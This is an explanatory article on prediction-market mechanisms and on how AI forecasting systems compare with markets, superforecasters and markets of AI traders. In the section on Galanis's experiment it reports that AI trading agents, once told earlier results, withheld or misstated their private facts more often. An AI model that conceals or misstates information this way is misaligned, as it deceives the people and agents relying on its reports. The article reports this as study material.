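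where the traders' average gives more weight to those with bigger budgets. The formula therefore counts as one more trader, who believes the opening price and has a budget of b. Suppose ten traders with budgets of 100 each all believe that the chance is 90%, and the market opens at 50%. If b is 100, trading stops at 88%. If b is 1,000, it stops at 75%.

By the same equation, changing b can make one design behave like a bookmaker, an exchange or anything in between. If b is large compared with the traders' money, the price stays near the sponsor's opening forecast, as it would with a bookmaker that ignores orders. If b is tiny, the price ends up where the traders would have set it by trading among themselves.

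Convergence error, by contrast, is larger when b is small. Each trader buys only a few contracts before the price reaches their limit, so their holdings take many rounds to reach the right size. Dudík and colleagues simulated ten traders betting on a question with five possible answers. A larger b gave smaller errors when the market ran for a short time, but a smaller b did better after many trades. They recommend setting b in proportion to the total money traders are willing to spend.

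A sponsor seldom knows that total in advance, and Chen and Pennock (2010) call the choice of b "more art than science". They describe a variant, from Othman and colleagues, in which b grows as people buy more contracts. Its prices add up to more than 1, similar to a bookmaker's overround. The market maker uses the proceeds to deepen the market and can make a profit.

### A dealer that keeps its own estimate

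A given purchase moves the LMSR's price by the same amount after ten trades as after ten thousand, if the starting price is the same. Glosten and Milgrom's dealer could become more certain of its estimate as evidence builds up. Brahma, Chakraborty and colleagues built an automatic dealer of that kind and compared it with the LMSR in *A Bayesian Market Maker* (2012).

The program keeps an estimate of the contract's value and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. It quotes a wider spread when the uncertainty is higher. Customers see a single price, ask for a quote on a chosen number of contracts, and accept or decline. A customer who asks for a quote to buy and then declines also provides evidence about the contract's value, because their valuation probably lies between the displayed price and the quote.

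After many trades, an earlier program of this type became so confident that its estimate barely moved, so it took a very long time to catch up when the true value jumped. The newer one calculates how likely its last few trades were at its current level of uncertainty and at twice that level. If the higher level fits better, as it usually does after a run of purchases with no sales, the program doubles its uncertainty and learns faster.

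Participants in the experiment traded in two markets at once while watching a dot move at random around a square on a screen. One contract paid according to how likely the dot was to reach the right edge before the left, and the other according to how likely it was to reach the bottom before the top. The Bayesian dealer ran one market and the LMSR the other, and Brahma and colleagues swapped them between experiments. Because the same people faced both price-setters at the same time, the result could not be affected by differences between two groups of customers, which spoil most comparisons of bookmakers with exchanges.

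Brahma and colleagues ran six experiments with between 9 and 17 students each. The LMSR lost money in all six, as its design implies, while the Bayesian dealer made a profit in five. Late in each experiment, when prices had had time to settle, the dealer's price was also closer to the true value than the LMSR's in five of the six. The gap was largest when participants saw the dot for only two minutes: on a scale from 0 to 100, the dealer's price was typically off by less than 1 point and the LMSR's by almost 15.

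Some of these results overstate how well the Bayesian dealer performs. In the first experiment, about 30,000 of its 47,000 profit came from one reckless participant who was willing to buy at 100. In the fourth, it lost 10,589, four times as much as the LMSR. The true value was 19, far below the opening price of 50, but participants could sell only contracts they already held, and both prices fell slowly. The students also had little at stake. *Comparing Prediction Market Structures, With an Application to Market Making* (Brahma, Das and Magdon-Ismail, 2010), an earlier version of the work, describes gift certificates of up to $15 and some extra course credit.

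The Bayesian dealer has no limit on its losses. In simulations with software traders, it lost less on average than the LMSR in every mix of traders and made large profits in several. But its worst single loss was 689,536, while the LMSR's was 10,397, the most the LMSR could lose. The experiments gave each participant a small piece of the evidence. According to the 2010 version, they did not cover markets in which one or a few insiders know the answer, where a dealer is most at risk. *ZeroSwap* (2023) applies Glosten and Milgrom's break-even condition to automated cryptocurrency exchanges, whose prices often lag behind those of larger venues.

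### Scores and profits

Outsiders can judge a price-setter by scoring its forecasts or by looking at its profit. In the LMSR, the two measures agree for anyone who trades once, because the profit is b times the improvement in the logarithmic score. On an exchange they can differ, because profit also depends on how much the trader chooses to stake.

Suppose a contract costs 60 cents and the true chance is 70%. One forecaster correctly estimates 70% and buys $10 worth. Another estimates 95% and buys $1,000 worth. Each has an expected profit of a sixth of its stake, or $1.67 for the first and $167 for the second. Their expected Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.21 and 0.2725, and the market price scores 0.22. The second forecaster is less accurate than the market price, but its expected profit is a hundred times the first's. Each forecaster has a 30% chance of losing its whole stake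 on a single question like this. Profit also depends on timing, since a trader who buys at 60 cents and sells at 65 makes money whatever the outcome.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, argue for scoring AI forecasters by accuracy instead of profit. They cite an earlier test in which six AI models traded with real money for 57 days. Every model lost between 16% and 31% on Kalshi, while losses on Polymarket averaged 1.1%. A difference this large suggests that the results depended heavily on where the models traded, not just on how well they forecast.

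In Foresight Arena, AI agents submit probabilities for questions from Polymarket but don't trade. Each agent registers an encrypted commitment to its forecasts and reveals them only after the deadline, so no agent can copy another. A program on a public blockchain, which the organisers cannot alter, computes a Brier score and an Alpha score. Alpha is the Brier score of Polymarket's price minus the agent's Brier score, so an agent that copies the market price gets an Alpha of zero. If the market price is 60%, the agent forecasts 80% and the event happens, the market scores 0.16, the agent scores 0.04, and Alpha is +0.12.

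Scores still need a lot of data. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that a test needs about 350 settled questions to have an 80% chance of detecting an agent's true advantage of 0.02 over the market. Detecting an advantage of 0.01 takes about four times as many.

Profit needs no separate enforcement, because a trader who is wrong loses money at settlement. A bad Brier score has no consequences for a forecaster unless someone ties pay or reputation to it. But profit is an especially poor guide to a bookmaker's accuracy, because much of it comes from margins and from shading prices against customers who don't shop around. Scores and profits both depend on an observable outcome, which some questions may never have.

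### A posted forecast that anyone can challenge

A forecaster could accept both kinds of accountability. It would publish a probability, say 10%, and let outsiders each bet against it up to the same limit. After settlement, the forecaster would pay the winners, and anyone could score its record.

In the simplest version, the forecaster offers to buy or sell up to 100 contracts each way at a fixed price of 10 cents per contract. It can lose at most $90 if the event happens and $10 if it doesn't. But if buyers take all 100 contracts, the forecaster learns only that someone thinks the chance is above 10%. An LMSR that opens at 10% would also show how far above, so the forecaster could publish the current market price beside its original forecast.

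A forecaster that opens an LMSR with its own money also has a reason to set an honest opening price. Its loss depends on the difference between the logarithmic scores of the final and opening prices, and Hanson shows that a sponsor expects to lose least by opening at its own belief. Unlike a soft bookmaker, it would have no margin to gain by shading its price. This argument assumes that the opening price doesn't affect where trading ends. If b is large compared with the traders' money, the opening price pulls the final price towards it, which weakens the incentive.

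With b = 100 and an opening price of 10%, the forecaster can lose at most $230 if the event happens and $10.50 if it doesn't. If its 10% forecasts are well calibrated, it will lose at most $32.50 a question on average, even if traders always end up certain of the right answer. Opening the LMSR at 50% instead would raise that limit to $69.30. Over 200 such questions, the expected loss is at most about $6,500 with the 10% opening price and $13,900 with the 50% one.

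Most corrections would be much smaller than that and would earn much less. Someone who knows that the chance is 15% and not 10% expects to gain only $1.22 by moving the price, too little to pay for an afternoon's research. To make the correction worth $100, the forecaster would need a b of about 8,200. It would then owe $18,800 if traders pushed the price to certainty and the event happened, though its expected cost would be only $100 if traders stopped at 15% and were right. The forecaster therefore has to set aside far more money than it expects to spend, particularly for unlikely events.

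Moving the price from 10% to 15% with a b of 8,200 costs about $470, so a $50 limit on each person's bets would leave most of the correction to other people. A higher limit, though, gives more influence to any one person who is wrong. Running the scheme would also take staff time to rule on outcomes and catch people who open several accounts.

Stock markets have a partial precedent in companies that pay a designated market maker to offer better terms than competition alone would produce. *Market Making Obligations and Firm Value* (Bessembinder, Hao and Zheng, 2012) models such contracts and predicts that they make prices more informative. The contracts are worth most to companies whose value is very uncertain and where some traders know much more than others. By the same reasoning, a forecaster with a limited budget should open challenges on the questions where outsiders are most likely to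 know something it doesn't, and publish and score its forecasts on the rest.

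## Does one AI aggregator forecast better than a market?

A prediction poll asks many people for a probability and combines their answers with a formula, without any trading. AI systems that aggregate forecasts do much the same with software agents. The experiments comparing polls of people with markets are older and better controlled than those comparing AI aggregators with markets.

### Polls against markets

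The first large experiment was *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov and colleagues, 2017), part of a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. More than 2,400 people forecast 261 events over two seasons. The researchers assigned them at random to a market or a poll. People in the market traded with each other, as on a betting exchange, and competed on earnings. People in the poll stated probabilities, alone or in teams, and competed on Brier scores. Teams had up to 15 members, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, and the researchers kept superforecasters out of the comparison. Random assignment avoids the problem with comparing bookmakers and exchanges, which have different customers.

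The market price beat the simple average of the poll's forecasts in both seasons. But team polls beat the market when a formula gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then recalibrated the result. In *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction* (Scientific American), Atanasov puts the reduction in error at 10 to 20%. The polls' advantage was largest at the start of long-running questions.

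Part of Atanasov's explanation is that a formula could identify good forecasters after about twenty questions and give them more weight, whereas in a market they gain influence only as they make money. The formula could also give more weight to people who revised their forecasts often and in small steps, who tended to be more accurate. Traders had to decide how much to stake, which meant judging how much they knew compared with everyone else. People are bad at this, and poll members who called themselves experts were not reliably more accurate than the rest. Atanasov allows that a market with thousands of traders and large stakes might have done better than this one, which had hundreds of traders.

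Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls*, collected market prices and stated probabilities from the same people. They assigned 535 volunteers to a market on 113 yes-or-no questions, which stayed open for an average of 102 days. Before placing an order, each trader had to state the probability that the event would happen. The researchers combined these probabilities using a formula whose settings they had fixed with an earlier year's data. The paper's scores add up the squared errors on "yes" and "no", so the table halves them to match the Brier scores used elsewhere.

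| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.1135 |
| Simple average of stated beliefs | 0.1415 |
| Average of the most recent fifth | 0.1245 |
| The same, with more weight on accurate forecasters | 0.1085 |
| The same, pushed away from 50% | 0.1050 |
| Midpoint of that forecast and the market price | 0.1050 |

The formula's lead over the price was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). The midpoint's lead was the same size but more consistent across questions, and was significant (p = 0.004). The traders had therefore entered useful information that their trades did not reflect in the price. In 16% of orders, the price was worse than the trader's stated belief justified.

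Neither method gave the volunteers strong incentives, because they earned a fixed $250 gift card for taking part in enough questions. The traders could also see the market price when they stated their beliefs. The experiment therefore shows that a formula can improve on a market by using information from it, but not that the formula could work without a market.

Two other studies suggest that a market's advantage is often small. *Prediction Without Markets*, by Goel, Reeves and colleagues, found that the Las Vegas football market, where bookmakers set the prices, was only 1% more accurate than a poll of enthusiasts and 3% more accurate than a simple statistical model. In laboratory tests by Healy and colleagues (2010), a multi-round poll beat an exchange-style market when there were few traders and the information was complex.

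Small groups of very good forecasters also do well. In July 2024, 39 superforecasters answered questions for ForecastBench, a running test of AI forecasters. Some of the questions came from prediction platforms, and 57 of those had settled by August 2026. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculates that the superforecasters' median scored 0.0830 on them and the market price 0.1003, where lower is better. The 95% interval for the gap runs from 0.0016 to 0.0354, so the true advantage could be tiny. The superforecasters had also seen a market price about ten days old, and some of their notes refer to it.

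### How Bridgewater's system combines forecasts

*AIA Forecaster* describes a system that the investment firm Bridgewater built. The system runs ten copies of an AI agent on each question. Each copy chooses its own searches, reads the news it finds and produces a probability. The copies' answers differ because they find different articles and because a language model's output is partly random.

The simplest way to combine ten forecasts is to average them. For any outcome,

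average score of the single forecasts = score of their average + variance of the forecasts

Suppose two copies give 80% and 40%, and the event happens. Their Brier scores are 0.04 and 0.36, which average 0.20. Their average forecast of 60% scores 0.16. The difference of 0.04 is the variance of the forecasts, since each is 20 points from the average. Averaging therefore beats the expected score of a forecast picked at random, whatever the outcome, unless the forecasts are identical. On 498 ForecastBench questions, a single forecast scored 0.1182 and the average of ten scored 0.1140, which implies that the copies typically differed from their average by about 6.5 points. Averaging doesn't correct errors that all ten copies share.

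Bridgewater then had a model read all ten forecasts with their reasoning and give a final probability. This did worse than averaging. The researchers read the model's reasoning and found that it gave too much weight to outliers. A model that had to pick the best of the ten forecasts did even worse.

The version that worked gave the model a narrower task. A supervisor agent looks for points on which the ten copies disagree, such as how often similar events have happened. It runs its own searches to settle them, then produces a new forecast and rates its confidence in the change as high, medium or low. The system uses the new forecast only if confidence is high, and otherwise keeps the average.

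| Method, on 498 ForecastBench questions | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model picks the best of ten forecasts | 0.1191 |
| One forecast at random | 0.1182 |
| Model weighs all ten | 0.1168 |
| Simple average | 0.1140 |
| Supervisor that searches | 0.1125 |
| Simple average with statistical correction | 0.1076 |

The supervisor improved on the average by 0.0015, about a quarter of what the statistical correction achieved.

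### Correcting hedged forecasts

The correction exists because language models hedge. *AIA Forecaster* gives the example of an event with an 85% chance that a model puts at 60%, and suggests that training on human ratings causes the habit. To undo it, Bridgewater uses a method called Platt scaling, which here means multiplying the logarithm of the odds by √3, or about 1.73. In terms of probabilities,

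corrected p = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ), with a = √3

Dana and colleagues used the same formula with a = 2. It turns 60% into 67%, 80% into 92% and 30% into 19%, and leaves 50% unchanged.

The correction worsens any forecast that is on the wrong side of 50%. Under the Brier score, moving a forecast from 60% to 67% helps if such events happen more than about 63.5% of the time, which is the midpoint of the two forecasts. The change is proportionally large at the extremes. A forecast of 5% becomes 0.6%, which is better only if such events happen less than about 2.8% of the time.

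The right strength for the correction therefore depends on the questions. Bridgewater took √3 from earlier research instead of fitting it to its own results, which avoids one way of overstating the system's accuracy. When it fitted the correction to a different set of questions and applied it to ForecastBench, the system scored 0.1104, better than with no correction but worse than 0.1076. The same correction also improves superforecasters' forecasts, though the system still scored better than they did, even at the strength that helped them most.

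Bridgewater reports the same 0.1076 for the complete system and for the corrected simple average, so its figures don't show how much the supervisor adds once the correction is in place.

### Against superforecasters and market prices

| Questions | AIA Forecaster | Superforecasters | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 498 from ForecastBench | 0.1076 | 0.1110 | |
| 76 of these, from prediction platforms | 0.0753 | 0.0740 | 0.0965 |
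| 1,610 from a liquid prediction market | 0.1258 | | 0.1106 |
| 64 live markets, August 2025 | 0.1002 | | 0.1111 |

The system's accuracy on ForecastBench was statistically indistinguishable from that of the superforecasters. Bridgewater also checked whether its search tools had leaked news from after the forecast date. Even under pessimistic assumptions about leaks, the score worsened by less than 1%.

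The system could see the market price on the 76 market questions. Without the price, it scored 0.085, which was still better than the market's score. But Dominus counts only 57 market questions from that round as settled a year later, so Bridgewater must have scored some of the 76 against something other than a final outcome, probably a later market price.

The 1,610 forecasts were a harder test. They cover 322 questions on politics, economics and AI, each at five dates, from markets with at least 5,000 contracts traded. The system scored 14% worse than the market, whereas Betfair and the bookmakers differed by under 1% in Franck's football study. On the 64 live markets, where the system could not see prices, it scored slightly better than the market, but the sample is too small to show which forecasts better.

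Bridgewater then asked whether mixing the system's forecast with the market price would beat the market price alone. On the 1,610 questions, the best mixture gave the market two-thirds of the weight and the system one-third, and it scored 0.106 against the market's 0.1106. If the market price is 40% and the system's forecast is 70%, this mixture is 50%.

The same algebra as for averaging explains how a worse forecast can improve a better one. If w is the weight on the AI system,

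mixture's score = w × AI score + (1 − w) × market score − w(1 − w) × D

where D is the average squared gap between the two forecasts. Bridgewater's scores and weights imply a D of about 0.045, so the system and the market typically differed by about 21 percentage points. The weighted average of their scores is 0.1156, and their disagreement takes off 0.0099. An AI system that copied the market price would have a D of zero and add nothing.

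### Early prices and late prices

In *TimeSeek*, Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026) studied when AI forecasts are useful over a market's life. They asked ten AI models to forecast 150 Kalshi markets at five points between opening and closing, without showing them the market price. With web search, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score 17% better than the market's just after opening, but 14% worse by the halfway point and 83% worse just before closing. Three other models also beat the market at the start, but none did at the end or overall.

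The last figure sounds worse than it is. Near the end of a market, the price is often close to 0 or 100%, so the market's score is close to zero and a slightly less accurate forecast can score many times worse. If the market price is 99%, a model's forecast is 93% and the event happens, the model's score is 49 times worse, although the forecasts differ by six points.

The pattern also depended on how close the market price was to 50%. When the price was within ten points of 50%, seven of the ten models beat it. When Claude disagreed with such a price by more than 20 points, the question resolved in the direction of Claude's forecast 81% of the time (68 cases). When the price was below 10% or above 90%, this happened in only 20% of equally large disagreements (81 cases). Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and newer models would probably stay ahead of the market for longer. But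 human polls also had their biggest lead over a market early in long questions, before much trading.

### The state of play in late 2026

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs regular contests between AI bots and professional forecasters. According to Metaculus, 173 bots forecast 297 questions in spring 2026, and ten professionals answered 99 of them. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the ten best bots, combined as a team, trailed the team of ten professionals by 0.26 points a question, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.935). A year earlier the gap had been 20 points.

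The points are 100 times the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities that the two teams gave to the actual outcome. A gap of 0.26 points is like giving the actual outcome 59.8% when the professionals gave it 60%, and a gap of 20 points is like giving it 49%.

A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, equivalent to about 53%. As in the experiments with people, who goes into the average matters a great deal, and a crowd not selected by track record does badly. Individual professionals still did better than individual bots, taking the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten the season before.

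ForecastBench provides weaker evidence for a similar result. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (p = 0.41). It was also the first AI system to rank above them on questions from prediction platforms. The superforecasters' answers date from July 2024, and the institute uses statistical extrapolation to compare them with systems that answered different questions up to two years later.

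Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters in 2024 worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas research shows that they do better in teams. It also says that the AI systems may be relying on the market prices in their instructions. One older model, GPT-4.5, gave forecasts that had a 0.994 correlation with those prices.

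Dominus tested this second objection on 423,396 forecasts. Of 527 entries on ForecastBench, 442 scored significantly worse than the market price on the day the forecasts were due. None scored significantly better after an adjustment for the number of tests. Without that adjustment, Cassi's best entry (ahead by 0.0220) and the superforecasters (ahead by 0.0173) did score significantly better.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the AI systems because the price in their instructions was ten days older than the one Dominus used. Copying the old price would have worsened the score by 0.0076. But ForecastBench also runs its own baseline models with and without that price. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50, they scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Most of these models' apparent forecasting skill therefore came from the market, and they still scored lower than the unchanged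 price, which would have scored 70.9.

In a Financial Times test summarised by Good Judgment, an AI system forecast the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions as well as the market did. The tie is unsurprising, given that the system explained one of its forecasts by saying it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers".

The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and machines, is a clearer sign of progress, although luck plays a large part because each cup has only about fifty questions. In spring 2026, people came first and second and an AI system from the company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. By 20 August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer cup, including first, according to de Neufville (2026) in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. AI systems finished that cup first and second, AFP reported in October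 in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, attributes the systems' success to their capacity for research. Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another.

By November, Alexander (2026) judged in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI forecasters were at least as good as the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, and that general-purpose models were about six months behind.

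Liu (2026), in *12个国产AI猜了100场球* ("12 Chinese AIs guessed 100 matches"), reports that twelve models picked the right result in 65.7% of cases over the first 100 matches of the 2026 World Cup, against 58.9% for the public. All twelve were wrong on 15 matches, 11 of them draws. This doesn't show that the models misjudged the chance of a draw, because a draw is seldom the most likely of the three results, so a forecaster who has to name one will rarely choose it. The contest also doesn't show whether the models forecast better than a market. They didn't give the probabilities needed for a fair comparison with bookmakers' odds or Betfair's, and Liu's article doesn't report how often the betting favourites won.

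### If the aggregator had to take bets

Nobody can bet against the aggregators in these tests, but some are held accountable by their scores. Metaculus records each bot's forecasts before the outcome is known, and developers compete for $175,000 a year in prizes, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026). Bridgewater tested most of its forecasts on events that had already happened, which makes it easier to improve the record by trying many versions. Its week of live questions in August 2025 did not have that weakness.

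Having to trade would change the result, because customers choose which forecasts to bet against. Suppose Bridgewater's system gives an event 50% while the exchange gives it 70%. With the weights from the 1,610 questions, the best estimate is about 63%. If the system had to sell contracts at 50 cents, anyone who had seen the exchange could buy them and expect to make 13 cents on each. A dealer with a Brier score only 0.015 worse than the market's would still lose money on most of its large disagreements with the exchange.

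The same system might do well as a trader. If a contract worth about 63 cents is trading at 70 cents on the exchange, the system could sell it and expect to make 7 cents before fees. Unlike a dealer, it can also decline to trade when the price is near 0 or 100%, where the models in *TimeSeek* were usually wrong to disagree with it. But a profit is far from assured, since all six AI models lost money in the real-money test that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite.

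A dealer could protect itself by widening its margin or by moving its price as bets came in, as sharp bookmakers do. It could also quote the two-to-one mixture from the start, giving the exchange's price two-thirds of the weight. That would be the most accurate price available, but it would depend on the exchange's traders. If they left, the dealer would lose the better of its two sources. Anyone who could manipulate the exchange's price could also move the dealer's.

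Alexander complains that prediction markets cover only a small sample of questions of general interest. An AI aggregator can quote a probability on any question, much as a bookmaker can invent a bet, and it is most useful where no market exists. Because it has no market price to use there, the relevant figures are the 0.085 that Bridgewater's system scored without the price, rather than the 0.075 it scored with it, and the index of about 50 for ForecastBench's baseline models. Even these figures come from questions that interested someone enough to open a market on them.

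## Do markets made up of AI traders pool information?

An AI aggregator can combine only what its agents have found, and ten copies of one model reading the same news will mostly find the same things. Trading could add something that averaging does not if the agents held different information.

Two agents start at 50% on a question, and each then sees a clue that raises its estimate to 70%. If they saw the same clue, the best combined forecast is 70%, the average of the two. If the clues are independent, each one multiplies the odds by 7/3, and the best combined forecast is 84%. An aggregator that receives only the two 70% forecasts can't distinguish these cases. Bridgewater's statistical correction would give 81%, which is nearly right for independent clues but 11 points too high for a shared one.

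In a market, the first agent can buy until the price is 70%. The second agent sees that price, infers that the first had good news, adds its own clue and buys until the price is 84%. This works only if the second agent judges correctly that its clue is new. If both agents had the same clue and the second treats it as new, the second counts it twice.

### Reading a clue from a price

Galanis tested whether AI agents can reason like this. In his experiment, three agents take turns using an LMSR to trade a yes-or-no contract on whether a company's profits will pass a threshold. Each has £1,000 and trades once, twice or three times. The answer depends on three facts, such as whether sales in one country will exceed a million. Each fact has an even chance of being Yes, independently of the others. The agents know the rule that connects the facts to the answer, and they know who has learned which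 facts. Their combined information always determines the answer.

In the version that Galanis calls Hard, each agent knows one of three facts, and the contract pays £1 only if all three are Yes, which they are. The first agent knows that its own fact is Yes, and the other two are both Yes with a probability of one in four, so it should trade until the price is 25%. The second agent can infer that the first agent's fact is Yes, because the first agent would otherwise have pushed the price to zero. The second agent's own fact is also Yes, so only one fact is still unknown to it, and it should move the price to 50%. The third agent can infer the other two facts from these trades and should move the price to 100%.

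Averaging fails here. Each agent alone puts the chance of Yes at 25%, so the average is 25%, although the three facts together prove that the answer is Yes. The statistical correction would lower the forecast to 13%.

The Easy and Medium versions are simpler. In Easy, the contract pays if at least two facts are Yes, so the second agent can be certain after one trade. Medium has the same rule as Hard, but the third agent's fact is No, so that agent knows the answer without interpreting anyone's trades.

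The Very Hard version adapts an old puzzle about three people who can see each other's hats but not their own. Each agent knows the two facts that belong to the others, and the contract pays only if exactly two of the three are Yes. All three are Yes, so the contract is worth nothing. The reasoning that should lead there goes as follows:

1. The first agent sees that facts 2 and 3 are Yes. The contract pays if fact 1 is No, so the agent sets the price at 50%. If facts 2 and 3 had both been No, the contract could not have paid and the price would have been zero. Everyone therefore learns that at least one of them is Yes.
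2. The second agent sees that facts 1 and 3 are Yes. It still can't tell whether fact 2 is, so it leaves the price at 50%.
3. The third agent sees that facts 1 and 2 are Yes, and must ask what the second agent would have done if fact 3 had been No. Since at least one of facts 2 and 3 is Yes, the second agent would have known that fact 2 was Yes, and that exactly two facts were. It would have pushed the price to 100%. It didn't, so fact 3 is Yes, and the third agent should push the price to zero.

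The decisive evidence is that the second agent did not move the price. Economic theory predicts that fully rational traders would reach the right price in all four versions, whatever the opening price (Ostrovsky, 2012).

### What the agents did

Galanis ran 1,772 markets in January 2026 with eight models in twelve teams of three. In April he ran another 576 with the newer models GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the table, a market is right if its final price was within 10 percentage points of the true value, and confidently wrong if it was more than 90 points away.

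| Version | Median probability of the right answer, January | Right, January | Right, April | Confidently wrong, January | Confidently wrong, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | almost 1 | 68.5% | 80.6% | 5.8% | 0% |
| Medium | almost 1 | 69.3% | 100% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Hard | 0.73 | 44.0% | 51.4% | 26.4% | 18.8% |
| Very Hard | 0.50 | 18.7% | 16.7% | 30.3% | 10.4% |

The newer models did better in the first three versions. In Very Hard they were right no more often, but far fewer markets were confidently wrong, and the share that ended within 10 points of 50% rose from 37.6% to 66.0%. This helps anyone who relies on the price, because a 50% forecast has a Brier score of 0.25 and a confidently wrong one scores at least 0.81. But a price of 50% contains no information about the answer. The four most capable January teams had already shown the same pattern, and in Hard those teams were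 confidently wrong about as often as the April models.

The medians make the markets look better than they were on average. The median Brier score in the January markets was 0.007, but the mean was 0.266, slightly worse than a fixed price of 50% would have scored. The April models had a mean score of 0.149 overall and 0.29 in both Hard and Very Hard.

The agents' profits support the same conclusion. An LMSR pays its traders, in total, for improving on the opening price, and Galanis calculates that agents who always reached the right answer would have gained £25 each on average. The actual agents lost £46 each in January. Measured by the logarithmic score, the final prices were therefore worse on average than the opening prices, which Galanis had simply set at 30%, 50% or 70%. Much of the loss came from a few markets. But the sponsor of an LMSR expects to pay for information, so a sponsor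 who keeps making money from the traders has reason to distrust the price.

Human traders have similar trouble. Galanis cites laboratory work in which most people reason no more than two steps about what others know. He also cites Page and Siemroth, who found that prices in 664 experimental markets with human traders reflected almost all the public information but less than half of the private information. The AI agents didn't recognise the hat puzzle. Their stated reasoning never mentioned it, although each model could describe it fairly accurately in a separate conversation.

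The experiment is limited as a test of forecasting because the three facts have the same values every time a version runs. Hard always settles Yes and Very Hard always settles No, so the results can't be used to measure calibration, and a team that habitually buys Yes would look skilled in Hard. Some of the success in Hard may come from such a habit, because the least capable teams drifted towards 75% in both versions. The design also gives the agents a complete list of the possible states of the world, which real forecasters never have.

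### Talking instead of trading

If the agents had told each other their facts, the answer would have been obvious. They could post public comments in half of the markets, but this did not improve accuracy. Running the market for nine rounds instead of three made no significant difference on average, nor did telling the agents to plan ahead.

Part of the reason is that an agent loses money by giving away a clue it could still trade on. Agents' private notes explaining their trades averaged 83.5 words, while their public comments averaged 40. An AI judge that compared the comments with the facts found that agents were most open in rounds 3, 6 and 9. A market could end after any of these rounds, but agents were more open in rounds 3 and 6 even when they knew the market would run for nine. The first two agents were also not noticeably more open at their own last trade, when honesty could no longer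 lose them money. Galanis interprets this as pattern-matching on the round number rather than planning.

He then ran 1,728 more markets in which he told the agents what the first wave had found, including that smarter teams set better prices and that public comments made no difference. Prices did not become more accurate, but the agents became more secretive. The gap in length between private notes and public comments grew by about 15 words, and agents withheld or misstated their facts more often.

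A market of AI agents is useful when the agents hold different information and nobody can collect it directly, for example because the agents work for different owners. The price then has to reflect that information, and the traders have to reason about each other well enough to infer it from the price. Someone who controls all three agents doesn't need a market, because the agents can hand over their facts and a few lines of code can work out the answer. Bridgewater's supervisor does something like this with the reasoning behind its ten forecasts.

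### How many forecasters a crowd is worth

If the agents share their mistakes, neither trading nor averaging will remove them. Statisticians have a formula for how much this matters. Suppose N forecasters each make errors with the same variance v, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. The variance of their average error is v(1 + (N − 1)r)/N. Independent forecasters would achieve the same variance with a crowd of

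effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

| Correlation between errors | 10 forecasters count as | 1,000 forecasters count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

A crowd of any size is equivalent to at most 1/r independent forecasters, where r is the correlation between the agents' errors. When r is 0.7, the first few agents provide almost all of the crowd's accuracy gain.

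*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured the correlation between AI traders' errors. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, traded through an LMSR on quiz questions with two answer choices. Each copy started with $100 and kept its winnings from one question to the next. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters.

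The ten-agent market picked the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent working alone. The gap is within the margin of error, so the safe conclusion is that the market added nothing. Two other runs with ten honest copies scored 68.0% and 70.4%, and markets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 agents all scored between 66% and 70%.

Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to preference training, which teaches a model to favour the answers that raters preferred. They compared versions of Tulu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, from before and after this step. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in one almost nine times as large. The larger model's accuracy also rose, from 67.9% to 78.1%. Preference training can therefore improve each forecaster while making it less useful to combine forecasts from many copies.

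Mixing models reduced the correlation most. Across four model families from different developers, it was 0.40, which makes ten agents equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Giving ten copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy. Making the models' answers more random also lowered it, but too much randomness reduced accuracy.

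These figures may not carry over to forecasting. The models were small, and the questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, on which models are especially likely to share mistakes. The agents followed a fixed betting rule and were usually 90% to 100% confident in their answers, right or wrong. The formula, which Begin and colleagues use only as an approximation, describes simple averages, whereas a market gives more weight to richer traders.

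Mixing models may also help less as the models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of several hundred models to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

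The 60% is a rate of agreement, so it can't be used as r in the formula. Some of the agreement must come from the questions, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would often choose them too. Still, the link with accuracy suggests that a crowd built from the best models may not be diverse. It also fits the Metaculus result in which a team of all 274 bots did much worse than the ten best, since enlarging the team mostly adds weaker bots without cancelling the errors they share.

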